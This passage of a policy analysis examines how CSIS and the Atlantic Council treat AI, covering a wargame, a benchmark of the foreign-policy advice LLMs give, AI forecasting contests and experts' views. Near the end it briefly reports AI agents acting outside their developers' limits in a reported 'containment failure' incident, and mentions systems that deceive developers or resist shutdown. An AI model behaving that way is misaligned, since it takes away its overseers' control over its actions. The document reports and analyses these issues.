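CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance without telling the players. It randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions.

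| Round | Choice or judgment | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types of response | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| 1 | Strength of response | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No |
| 2 and 3 | Part of the battle network to attack | Mainly decision systems | Mainly weapons | No |
| 2 | Likely result of Green's response | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
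| 3 | Likely result of Green's response | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| 3 | Military response | Limited strikes | More aggressive strikes, still without nuclear weapons | Yes |

The discussions help explain the one significant difference. Players who knew about Purple's AI saw their limited strikes as a signal to both Purple's leaders and its algorithms that a way out remained. Players who did not know about it argued for "escalating to de-escalate," with a stronger conventional strike to make up for what they did not know about Purple.

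Players also worried about how AI would interpret their actions. In the first round, both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, even though its automated warning systems might mistake the extra aircraft and sensors for preparations to attack. In the second, some players in the less informed group feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and worsen the advice they gave Purple's leaders.

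### How strong is the evidence?

With so few players, CSIS could detect only very large differences. If the groups had 14 and 15 members and about half of each chose some option, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.25 ÷ 14 + 0.25 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.19, or 19 points.

A difference would therefore need to reach about 37 points to be statistically significant, so AI could have had a sizable effect in the first five rows of the table without reaching that threshold.

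The sixth row could also be due to chance. If CSIS used the usual 5 percent threshold and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent. Players in the same room also talked to each other, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

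### What an experiment can show about a driver

A reader who applies the removal test to a scenario has to guess what would have happened without AI. Even a small experiment can instead use a second group to show what happens when only the AI is different.

In the final draft of "Closed Strait," for example, the analyst decided that Sudland would close the strait because Norland had an AI system that could find its submarines. An experimenter could randomly assign players to two groups, giving one group that situation and the other the same situation without the AI system. If most players in both groups closed the strait, AI would not be the driver, even if the story was convincing. Random assignment stops the experimenter from putting all the cautious players in one group.

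In the CSIS exercise, Purple had AI in both rooms, and only the players' knowledge of it differed. Purple also made the same moves in both rooms, so its AI could not misread a radar signal or launch an attack too quickly. AI could affect the crisis only through what the players believed about it.

CSIS therefore goes too far when it says the results run "contrary to perspectives that see AI/ML as inherently escalatory" (ML stands for machine learning). Testing that idea would require a group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests for future research. The exercise offers tentative evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI can make people respond more forcefully. Since play stopped after the third set of choices, it is unclear whether the more forceful response would have ended the crisis or made it worse.

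The exercise also barely covers frontier AI. Its AI processes military data and helps officials decide, and CSIS assumes that no senior leader would hand over all decisions to an algorithm. CSIS advises the national security community to "stop worrying about Skynet," the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. It worries instead that nuclear powers could misunderstand each other's systems, so it recommends that American and Chinese officials discuss military automation before a crisis over Taiwan.

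### Foreign policy advice from AI models

People made all the decisions in *Algorithmic Stability*. The Futures Lab later worked with the company Scale AI on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to find out what AI models would advise. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios, 100 for each of four kinds of decision.

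| Kind of decision | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Use force or refrain; some questions add a threat of force | Significant differences between models |
| Intervention | Stay out or commit resources, from disaster relief to overthrowing a government | All models favored some involvement |
| Cooperation | Join, keep and enforce agreements, or refuse | More than 75% of answers cooperative for each of the five main countries |
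| Alliances | Balance against a rising power, or choose one of three alternatives | All models mostly favored balancing |

In one escalation scenario, a country declares a border treaty void, but its neighbor insists that the treaty stands. The disputed land has valuable resources, and the model has to advise the first country either to accept the border or to send troops to occupy the area. The researchers put real pairs of countries into each scenario, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico, which turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions. They averaged the results by scenario so that those with many pairs would not dominate.

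Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 72B advised force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the only options were to use force or refrain, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

The scenarios were not identical for every country, which could have caused the gap. But when Jensen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the scenarios that all five countries shared, the results were largely the same. The researchers suggest that the training data may link a country's type of government to its behavior, though they did not test this.

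The test's design partly explains the result for alliances. Balancing was an option in every alliance question, while each alternative appeared in only some of them, so balancing was bound to look more popular than any one alternative.

### From test answers to real use

Jensen and colleagues tried to make the test resemble ordinary use. They applied the standard chat format to openly released models and questioned the closed commercial models five times to allow for varying answers. But answering a multiple-choice question is still very different from working with an official, who would supply documents, ask follow-up questions and then decide whether to take the advice.

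The models' answers also depend on which options the test offers. Gemini chose force fairly often when the only alternative was restraint, but when threatening force was also an option, it chose that most of the time. Whether Gemini counts as hawkish therefore depends partly on how the tester writes the question. An official who asked for three ways to calm a crisis might get sensible advice from any of the seven models.

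The benchmark also has no human results for comparison, so a model that advises force in 40 percent of the scenarios could be more or less aggressive than experienced diplomats. Jensen and colleagues stress that foreign policy questions often have no objectively correct answer, and they suggest giving the same scenarios to human experts. Until someone does, governments can use the benchmark to rank the models against each other but not to identify which gives the best advice.

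The ranking is still useful because two government offices could ask the same question about the same crisis and get opposite recommendations if they had bought different models. Even closely related models can differ. The smaller Llama 3.1 model advised force far more often than the 70-billion-parameter version, which is a good reason for an office to test the exact model it plans to use.

AI is the adviser in this benchmark, and the paper's sample scenarios are about borders, trade, foreign governments and alliances, not AI. Jensen and colleagues have not released the full set because they want to reuse it and keep the questions out of future models' training data. They criticize "alarmist" accounts of AI catastrophe and describe language models as tools that reflect their data and their developers' choices. The benchmark addresses the narrower danger that a government will use a model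 for decisions the model was never designed to support.

### Later versions of the benchmark

CSIS has continued to work on the benchmark. In April 2025, *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* summarized results for eight models and added France to the list of countries that receive more escalatory advice. *Hawkish AI?* extended the test to the Chinese company DeepSeek and said CSIS's lab was updating an online dashboard with evaluations of new models as they came out.

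A conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It placed DeepSeek V3, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro-002 and Llama 3.1 8B among the more escalatory models. All eight models in that version first came out in 2024, so its results are a poor guide to the systems governments could buy in late 2026.

CSIS has used the results to argue for diplomacy in *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which warns of "concerning escalatory tendencies" in Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, and urges the two leaders to discuss common benchmarks. Both Chinese models in the 2026 version are in the more escalatory group, but so are two American ones, Gemini and the small Llama. Two Chinese models are also too few to show that nationality is the cause.

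CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* also proposes that the US government run such tests itself, as part of its regular comparisons of how allies and adversaries adopt AI. It suggests checking whether models behave differently in different languages. The original study did not cover this, as all its questions were in English.

### The Atlantic Council's questions to chatbots

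For the 2036 edition of Global Foresight, the Atlantic Council's technology specialists used chatbots as forecasters, giving them questions from the 2025 survey. The Atlantic Council presented the experiment on February 10, 2026, as part of a set of short videos. The written edition includes comments from the specialists but not the chatbots' answers, the model names or the prompts, so its readers cannot compare the chatbots' forecasts with those of the human respondents.

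The comparison would be difficult even if the answers were published. The human results are percentages of respondents, such as the 58 percent who expected AGI by 2036. A chatbot's "yes" to the same question is a single response, and asking it a hundred times would not be the same as surveying a hundred independent experts. The Council could ask each chatbot for a probability instead, but it would then need probabilities from its human respondents too.

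The chatbots may also have had access to the results of earlier surveys, which are online, so a chatbot that predicted a conflict over Taiwan might be repeating what the Council's experts had said a year before. Since most of the questions are about 2036, nobody will know for years whether the humans or the chatbots were more accurate.

### The specialists' doubts

The specialists did not expect much from AI as a forecaster. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who helps lead the Atlantic Council's technology programs, told the Council that she would not trust current systems to forecast global affairs, because these depend so much on human decisions that follow no regular pattern. She thought AI was better suited to weather, traffic and aircraft maintenance, where data is plentiful and patterns are stable. She said an AI system might identify the leading contenders for the Super Bowl but could not foresee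 a tackle that ends a star player's season.

Her colleagues had related concerns. Trey Herr pointed out that language models predict the next word, while a question about the world's future is "big" and "unbounded." He expected better answers from chatbots built for geopolitics or connected to a relevant database, but thought they were some way off. Trisha Ray said AI's lack of direct experience of the world was a fundamental barrier, though she could imagine people and models making better forecasts together. Emerson Brooking thought policymakers would be "very poorly served" by asking a language model what would happen next.

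These doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores since 2024. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
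|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When the Council published its interviews, the latest score was −20.03, the worst in the series. The gap nearly disappeared in the next round.

### AI forecasting in 2026

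Other results from 2026 are similar. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Robert de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that in late August an AI system was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places.

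Some skeptics, including the forecaster de Neufville, have changed their minds. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close. He has an interest in the answer because he works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support his later view.

DeBlanc-Knowles is right that AI cannot foresee a freak injury, but human forecasters can't either. Her argument that human decisions are too irregular to predict would also apply to both. A policymaker choosing between them needs to know which is more accurate on average, and by the summer of 2026 the best bots and professional forecasters were about equally accurate.

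People still have some advantages. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in Wilson's individual ranking for the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten, so the choice of system matters a lot. The tie between the top teams is statistical, meaning the data are too noisy to show which was better.

Brooking's warning about asking a chatbot what will happen next has so far held up better than the others. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the most successful AI forecasters are usually specialized systems from startups, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Herr's hope for more specialized tools has therefore come true sooner than he expected, although these systems are built for forecasting in general and are not the geopolitical chatbots he described.

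Brooking also fears that people will hand over their thinking about the future to machines and consider only the possibilities that the machines generate. Better forecasts could make this problem more serious, because people would be more tempted to rely on an accurate AI forecaster than on a poor one. This is a real danger for scenario writers, whose job includes describing futures that few people expect.

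### Could AI forecasters help to identify drivers?

The contests mostly test short-range predictions. One question in the spring round, for example, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Success on such questions does not show that AI can forecast the balance of power ten years ahead, and there is little evidence that people can do it either.

For foresight, the more useful skill would be conditional forecasting, or estimating how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose an AI forecaster put the chance of a world war by 2036 at 40 percent if AGI arrives by then and 25 percent if it does not. The 15-point difference would measure how closely the two are linked in its forecasts. The Atlantic Council has not published this comparison for its human respondents. A link in the forecasts, like one in the survey answers, would not prove that AGI causes war.

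Alexander lists conditional forecasts among AI's remaining challenges. They are also hard to check. AGI will either have arrived by 2036 or not, so only one of the two estimates can be compared with what happens.

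## What the institutions' technology specialists and leaders say about AI

AI specialists at both institutions write about subjects that the general scenarios leave out, including AGI, AI companies, and AI agents that get past their developers' controls. They disagree about how far the technology will advance. One Atlantic Council expert considers general AI highly likely, while another expects progress to reach something like a ceiling soon. A result from 2025 contradicts one of the specialists' claims about AI's limits, and tests from 2026 are evidence against the predicted ceiling. Most of their other claims remain unresolved.

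The Council's leaders sound more certain. In spring 2026, its president and its Commission on AI said that AI will reshape world politics, but neither set out alternative futures.

### Five specialists, five views

For the 2036 edition, the Atlantic Council asked five members of its technology programs how AI would develop over the next decade and beyond.

| Specialist | Position at the Council | View of AI's progress |
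|---|---|---|
| Graham Brookie | Vice president for technology programs and strategy | General AI is highly likely, but AI cannot produce new information |
| Tess deBlanc-Knowles | Senior director, Technology Programs | Robotics could greatly increase AI's impact, or a loss of public trust could slow it |
| Emerson Brooking | Director of strategy, Digital Forensic Research Lab | Progress will soon reach something that feels like a ceiling |
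| Trey Herr | Senior director, Cyber Statecraft Initiative | The market bubble will burst and some AI firms will fail |
| Trisha Ray | Associate director, GeoTech Center | AI, as people use it now, is not yet transformational |

Some of these views are compatible, despite appearances. A market crash would not rule out general AI, and Herr thinks it could even help, because it would free data centers, computing power and skilled people for new work. Brookie shares the view of general AI held by the 58 percent in the 2025 survey, but he gives no date for its arrival, so he could still be right if progress stalled for some years.

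Herr and Ray disagree more directly about how important AI already is. Herr calls it one of the biggest changes in digital technology in fifty years. He compares it to the personal computer, which let people use a computer without asking an institution for time on one, and he thinks AI has similarly put complex research into everyone's hands. Ray sees AI as a continuation of the digital revolution. She measures it against the industrial revolution, which moved economic growth from farms to cities and also changed politics. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what to compare AI with, since Ray could accept everything Herr says about the personal computer and still not call AI a revolution.

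### Can AI produce new knowledge?

Brookie told the Council that AI "can't expand the universe of knowledge that we're currently training on," but that it can find insights and trends that would take people a long time to spot.

Nine months before the Council published the interviews, Google DeepMind (2025) reported a result that counted against his view. *AlphaEvolve* describes a system that searches for better algorithms. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions feed the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm multiplies 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so using it twice, first on blocks of the 4×4 grid and then inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. The new method could hardly have been in the models'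 training data.

Brookie could still be right in the strict sense that a mathematical discovery only draws out what the axioms already imply, and so adds no new information. But that is also true of every proof by a human mathematician, and nobody concludes that mathematicians add nothing to knowledge.

A better defense of Brookie's point is that some facts require observation. A model cannot infer from old text how many warships left a port this morning. Brookie was answering a question about predicting the future, where such facts matter a great deal, so his point has some merit for world affairs, but it is wrong as a general statement about AI.

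It is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast. The Council's 2025 survey defined AGI as matching or exceeding people at any task, which would include original research. Either Brookie thought the limit was temporary or he had a weaker kind of general AI in mind.

DeBlanc-Knowles made the related claim that an AI system cannot creatively think of an event with no precedent. AlphaEvolve's result does not settle that claim, because it shows invention in a field with exact rules, and imagining a new kind of political crisis may be a different skill.

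### Brooking's ceiling

Brooking argued that AI's abilities have grown exponentially because companies have devoted exponentially more processing power and energy to it. He expects growth to reach a limit because that increase cannot continue forever. He is surely right about the limit on computing power, but his argument also assumes that progress depends on computing power alone, which is doubtful.

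One check is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, imply diminishing returns. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, and the gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.09 to 0.08.

Better training methods can offset this. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A shortage of computing power would not necessarily stop such gains. But the study covers models from 2012 to 2023, and it found that growth in computing power contributed more than better methods did, which partly supports Brooking's view. A fall in loss also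 does not reliably produce a matching increase in useful work.

Tests on practical tasks by the evaluation group METR show no ceiling. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026. The model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more. The uncertainty is large (8.5 to 55 hours), partly because METR was running short of tasks hard enough to measure the model. Any ceiling in early 2026 was in reliability. No model scored well at a 95 percent success rate, because all of them still failed on some quick tasks.

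Opinion has also moved away from Brooking's forecast. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, though their forecast could be as wrong as Brooking's.

There was no clear sign of the ceiling in 2026, but "soon" has no date, and a slowdown in 2028 would still fall well within the Council's ten-year horizon. Brooking also suggested watching the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. He said exponential growth there might put AI on a path to AGI. By his figures, the window had grown from about 4,000 characters at ChatGPT's launch to 100,000 a year later and as much as 2 million by the time of the interview. That is a 25-fold increase in the first year and roughly 4.5-fold in each of the next two, which is slower but still exponential.

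### Money, trust and access

Herr gave no date for the bursting of the bubble. In June, the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of its Commission on AI, still treated a market correction as a possibility. It could come if companies had oversold AI's short-term benefits, or if a rise in interest rates made data centers harder to finance. The Commission's leaders also noted that an American AI company had become the first to reach a value of $5 trillion. One would expect prices like that both in a lasting boom and shortly before a crash, so they don't help to show which is more likely.

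DeBlanc-Knowles described a chain of events in which a public that already distrusts AI hears about a series of accidents, businesses come to see the technology as risky, and investment declines. The Commission cites a 2025 poll in which 60 percent of Americans somewhat or fully distrusted AI, and Kempe described in an Atlantic Council column how graduating students booed speakers who mentioned it. It is an open question whether accidents will turn that distrust into a fall in investment. It is also uncertain whether "world models," which predict the next action where language models predict the next word, will carry AI into robotics, as DeBlanc-Knowles more hopefully forecast.

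Brooking worried that the most capable systems would become so expensive and need so much energy that only a few people could use them. Two months later, on April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it only to a closed group of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Brooking was right that access could narrow, but Anthropic limited it because of concern about the model's hacking abilities, which he had not mentioned.

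Ray predicted that in 2026 countries would go "all in" on sovereign AI, meaning systems that follow national law, protect national security, benefit the home economy and reflect national values. She added that no country can build every layer of the technology alone. In June the Commission found that the push for digital sovereignty had grown stronger over the previous year, but that using government contracts to favor local firms over American ones was still more a risk than a reality. Ray contributed to the Commission's report, so it does not independently confirm her prediction.

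Her view that AI was not yet transformational also had decent support at the time. US Census data cited by the Commission put AI use at 38 percent in the information sector, 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would have to reach factories and freight. These figures measure how widely firms use AI, not how much it changes their work, so they are not enough to determine exactly when AI becomes transformational.

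### Kempe's warning about Mythos

Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, comes much closer to calling AI a revolution. In a column for the Council on April 30, 2026, he compared it to the Second Industrial Revolution and called Mythos, not the war in Iran, "the most consequential geopolitical warning signal for this moment."

Kempe argues that wars like the one in Iran are deadly, but governments know how to analyze them, deter an opponent and limit escalation. They have no comparable methods for AI. He cites reports that Mythos can, without human help, find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws in the systems behind banks, communications and infrastructure. He takes this as an early sign of a world in which whoever uses the best AI first has the advantage in cyberspace and on the battlefield.

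He thinks democracies are badly prepared for that world because elected leaders do not understand the systems they are supposed to regulate, and the heads of AI companies are busy fighting each other. After the Industrial Revolution, it took decades and two world wars to build a stable international order, and he warns that there may not be that much time with AI.

The claim that Mythos is dangerous is well supported. Anthropic itself said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Kempe has weaker evidence that officials are alarmed. He writes that financial leaders visiting the Council raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth or debt, but readers cannot check this.

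It is also unclear whether attackers gain most, because defenders who get a model first can look for the same flaws and repair them. That head start may be short, since a US official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. The contrast with Iran is also less sharp than the column suggests, because the US military used AI in its operations there, according to the Commission.

AI is a driver in this argument. Kempe expects countries that lead in AI to grow faster, govern differently and fight differently, and he asks whether governments will treat the technology as a race or create new rules and institutions for it. These two uncertainties, who will lead in AI and how the world will govern it, are close to the axes that the Council on Foreign Relations used for its four futures. Kempe wrote a warning about them, though he could have used them to build a set of scenarios.

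### The Commission on AI

Kempe also served on the Council's Commission on AI, which worked from October 2025 to June 2026. The final chapter of the commission's report repeats almost word for word his sentence about countries that lead in AI.

The Commission aimed to produce a plan for lasting US leadership in AI. Two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, were honorary co-chairs. Most of the commissioners came from technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Council staff and contributors wrote the chapters, and the Council says donors have no control over its conclusions. Even so, companies that sell AI would gain from several proposals, such as federal incentives to adopt it. Other proposals would cost them money, such as making data centers pay in full for infrastructure that only they use.

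| Area | Problem | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal funding for AI research has leveled out at about $3.3 billion a year | Double non-defense funding annually until it reaches $32 billion |
| Talent | Immigration rules deter researchers, and schools are unprepared | Create a visa for AI innovators, train teachers and recruit more experts into government |
| Governance | Federal agencies and states follow a patchwork of rules | Set federal standards for risk levels, transparency and incident reporting |
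| Supply chain | A few firms make the most advanced chips, and federal cybersecurity bodies have lost capacity | Extend support for US chip production and rebuild those bodies |
| Energy | The US added 55 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while China added 543 | Modernize the grid and speed up permits |
| Allies and partners | Other countries fear dependence on American technology | Develop an "allied AI stack" with shared standards |

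The report is most useful where it compares ambitions with budgets. For example, a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year, for a national program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. The program receives about $30 million. The Commission also wants a national scorecard that separates early warning signs, such as growing delays in connecting power plants to the grid, from later results, such as productivity gains.

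These statements include a few one-sentence hypotheticals, such as one in which adversaries are the first to acquire game-changing AI tools for cyberattacks, but no scenarios that contrast different possible futures.

The Commission does not define AGI or give a date for it. The paragraph under the heading "Risks of frontier models and AGI" covers safety testing, cyber threats and weapons of mass destruction but does not mention AGI. Elsewhere, the Commission says Silicon Valley's race to build AGI draws attention away from putting existing AI to use.

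The Commission gives loss of control a little more space. In the chapter on allies, it warns that AI agents could undermine human control more than earlier models did. In the final chapter, it asks what would happen to mutual defense commitments if automated systems made life-and-death decisions faster than allied governments could consult each other. It does not discuss a system that deceives its developers or resists shutdown.

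Its starting point helps explain these gaps. The Commission assumes that AI will change world politics and asks only whether Americans and their partners will lead. It therefore treats AI's advance as a trend and leadership as the driver. The Commission acknowledges that growth in capabilities could level off, but says the social effects would continue anyway. That may be true, but a government would probably want a different energy plan if progress stalls than if AGI arrives in 2028.

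### CSIS's AI center

CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center studies AI governance, national security and competition between countries. Much of its recent work is about how armies use AI now. CSIS listed ten items from the center between May 28 and July 2, 2025, six of them about drones or military autonomy. The other four were podcast episodes that touched on frontier AI, including Meta's new superintelligence lab, safety concerns about an Anthropic model and a discussion of AGI in Congress. Of ten items from March 6 to April 13, 2026, half were about drones or Ukraine's defense, and none had AGI in its title.

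The center turned to control over AI systems later that year, after a cyber incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 24, Mehta (2026) wrote in *Out of Bounds* about "containment failures," in which AI agents act outside the limits their developers set. He argued that the incident exposed deep flaws in both the leading labs' security and the regulation of AI. This was a small-scale loss of control, far short of a system that people can no longer stop, but it actually happened, and none of the six scenarios for 2035 includes anything like it.

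In September, CSIS published a report by Christopher Collins and Aalok Mehta on the state of global AI governance before the US-China summit. It also published a commentary in which Mehta asked whether the industry's growing support for "pacing the frontier" would change anything.

None of these titles mentions a set of scenarios or a date for AGI. But a podcast about chip exports could easily include a forecast, so the titles are weak evidence of whether the center has taken a position on when AGI will arrive.

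### Do the AI specialists help to write the general scenarios?

CSIS's technology specialists have made only a small documented contribution to its scenario work. Greg Allen of the AI center commented on *Trust Fails*, but only after the Brzezinski Chair had drafted it. The Futures Lab, the other CSIS unit that works closely with AI, appears as a separate program in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* listings.

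The Atlantic Council's technology specialists contribute to its foresight series, but so far they have no documented role in writing its scenarios. In his introduction to the 2036 edition, Engelke describes their videos as a new third component, alongside the survey and the snow leopards. That edition has no scenarios. The 2035 scenarios list Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo as authors, and it is unclear whether they consulted the technology staff. The Commission's report lists none of the three among its authors and contributors. Kempe has a formal role in both projects, as a commissioner and as an executive editor of the strategy paper series that includes Global Foresight, but neither title shows that he influenced the scenarios.

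This separation is plausibly one reason AI has a small part in the general scenarios, since the Council's cybersecurity specialists had already published a scenario with AI as a driver in 2019. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the 2035 set was written by people who already knew of the survey's AGI forecast.

The five specialists also would not have given scenario writers a single forecast to build on. That is an advantage, since the writers could use Brookie's general AI and Brooking's ceiling as the two ends of an axis.
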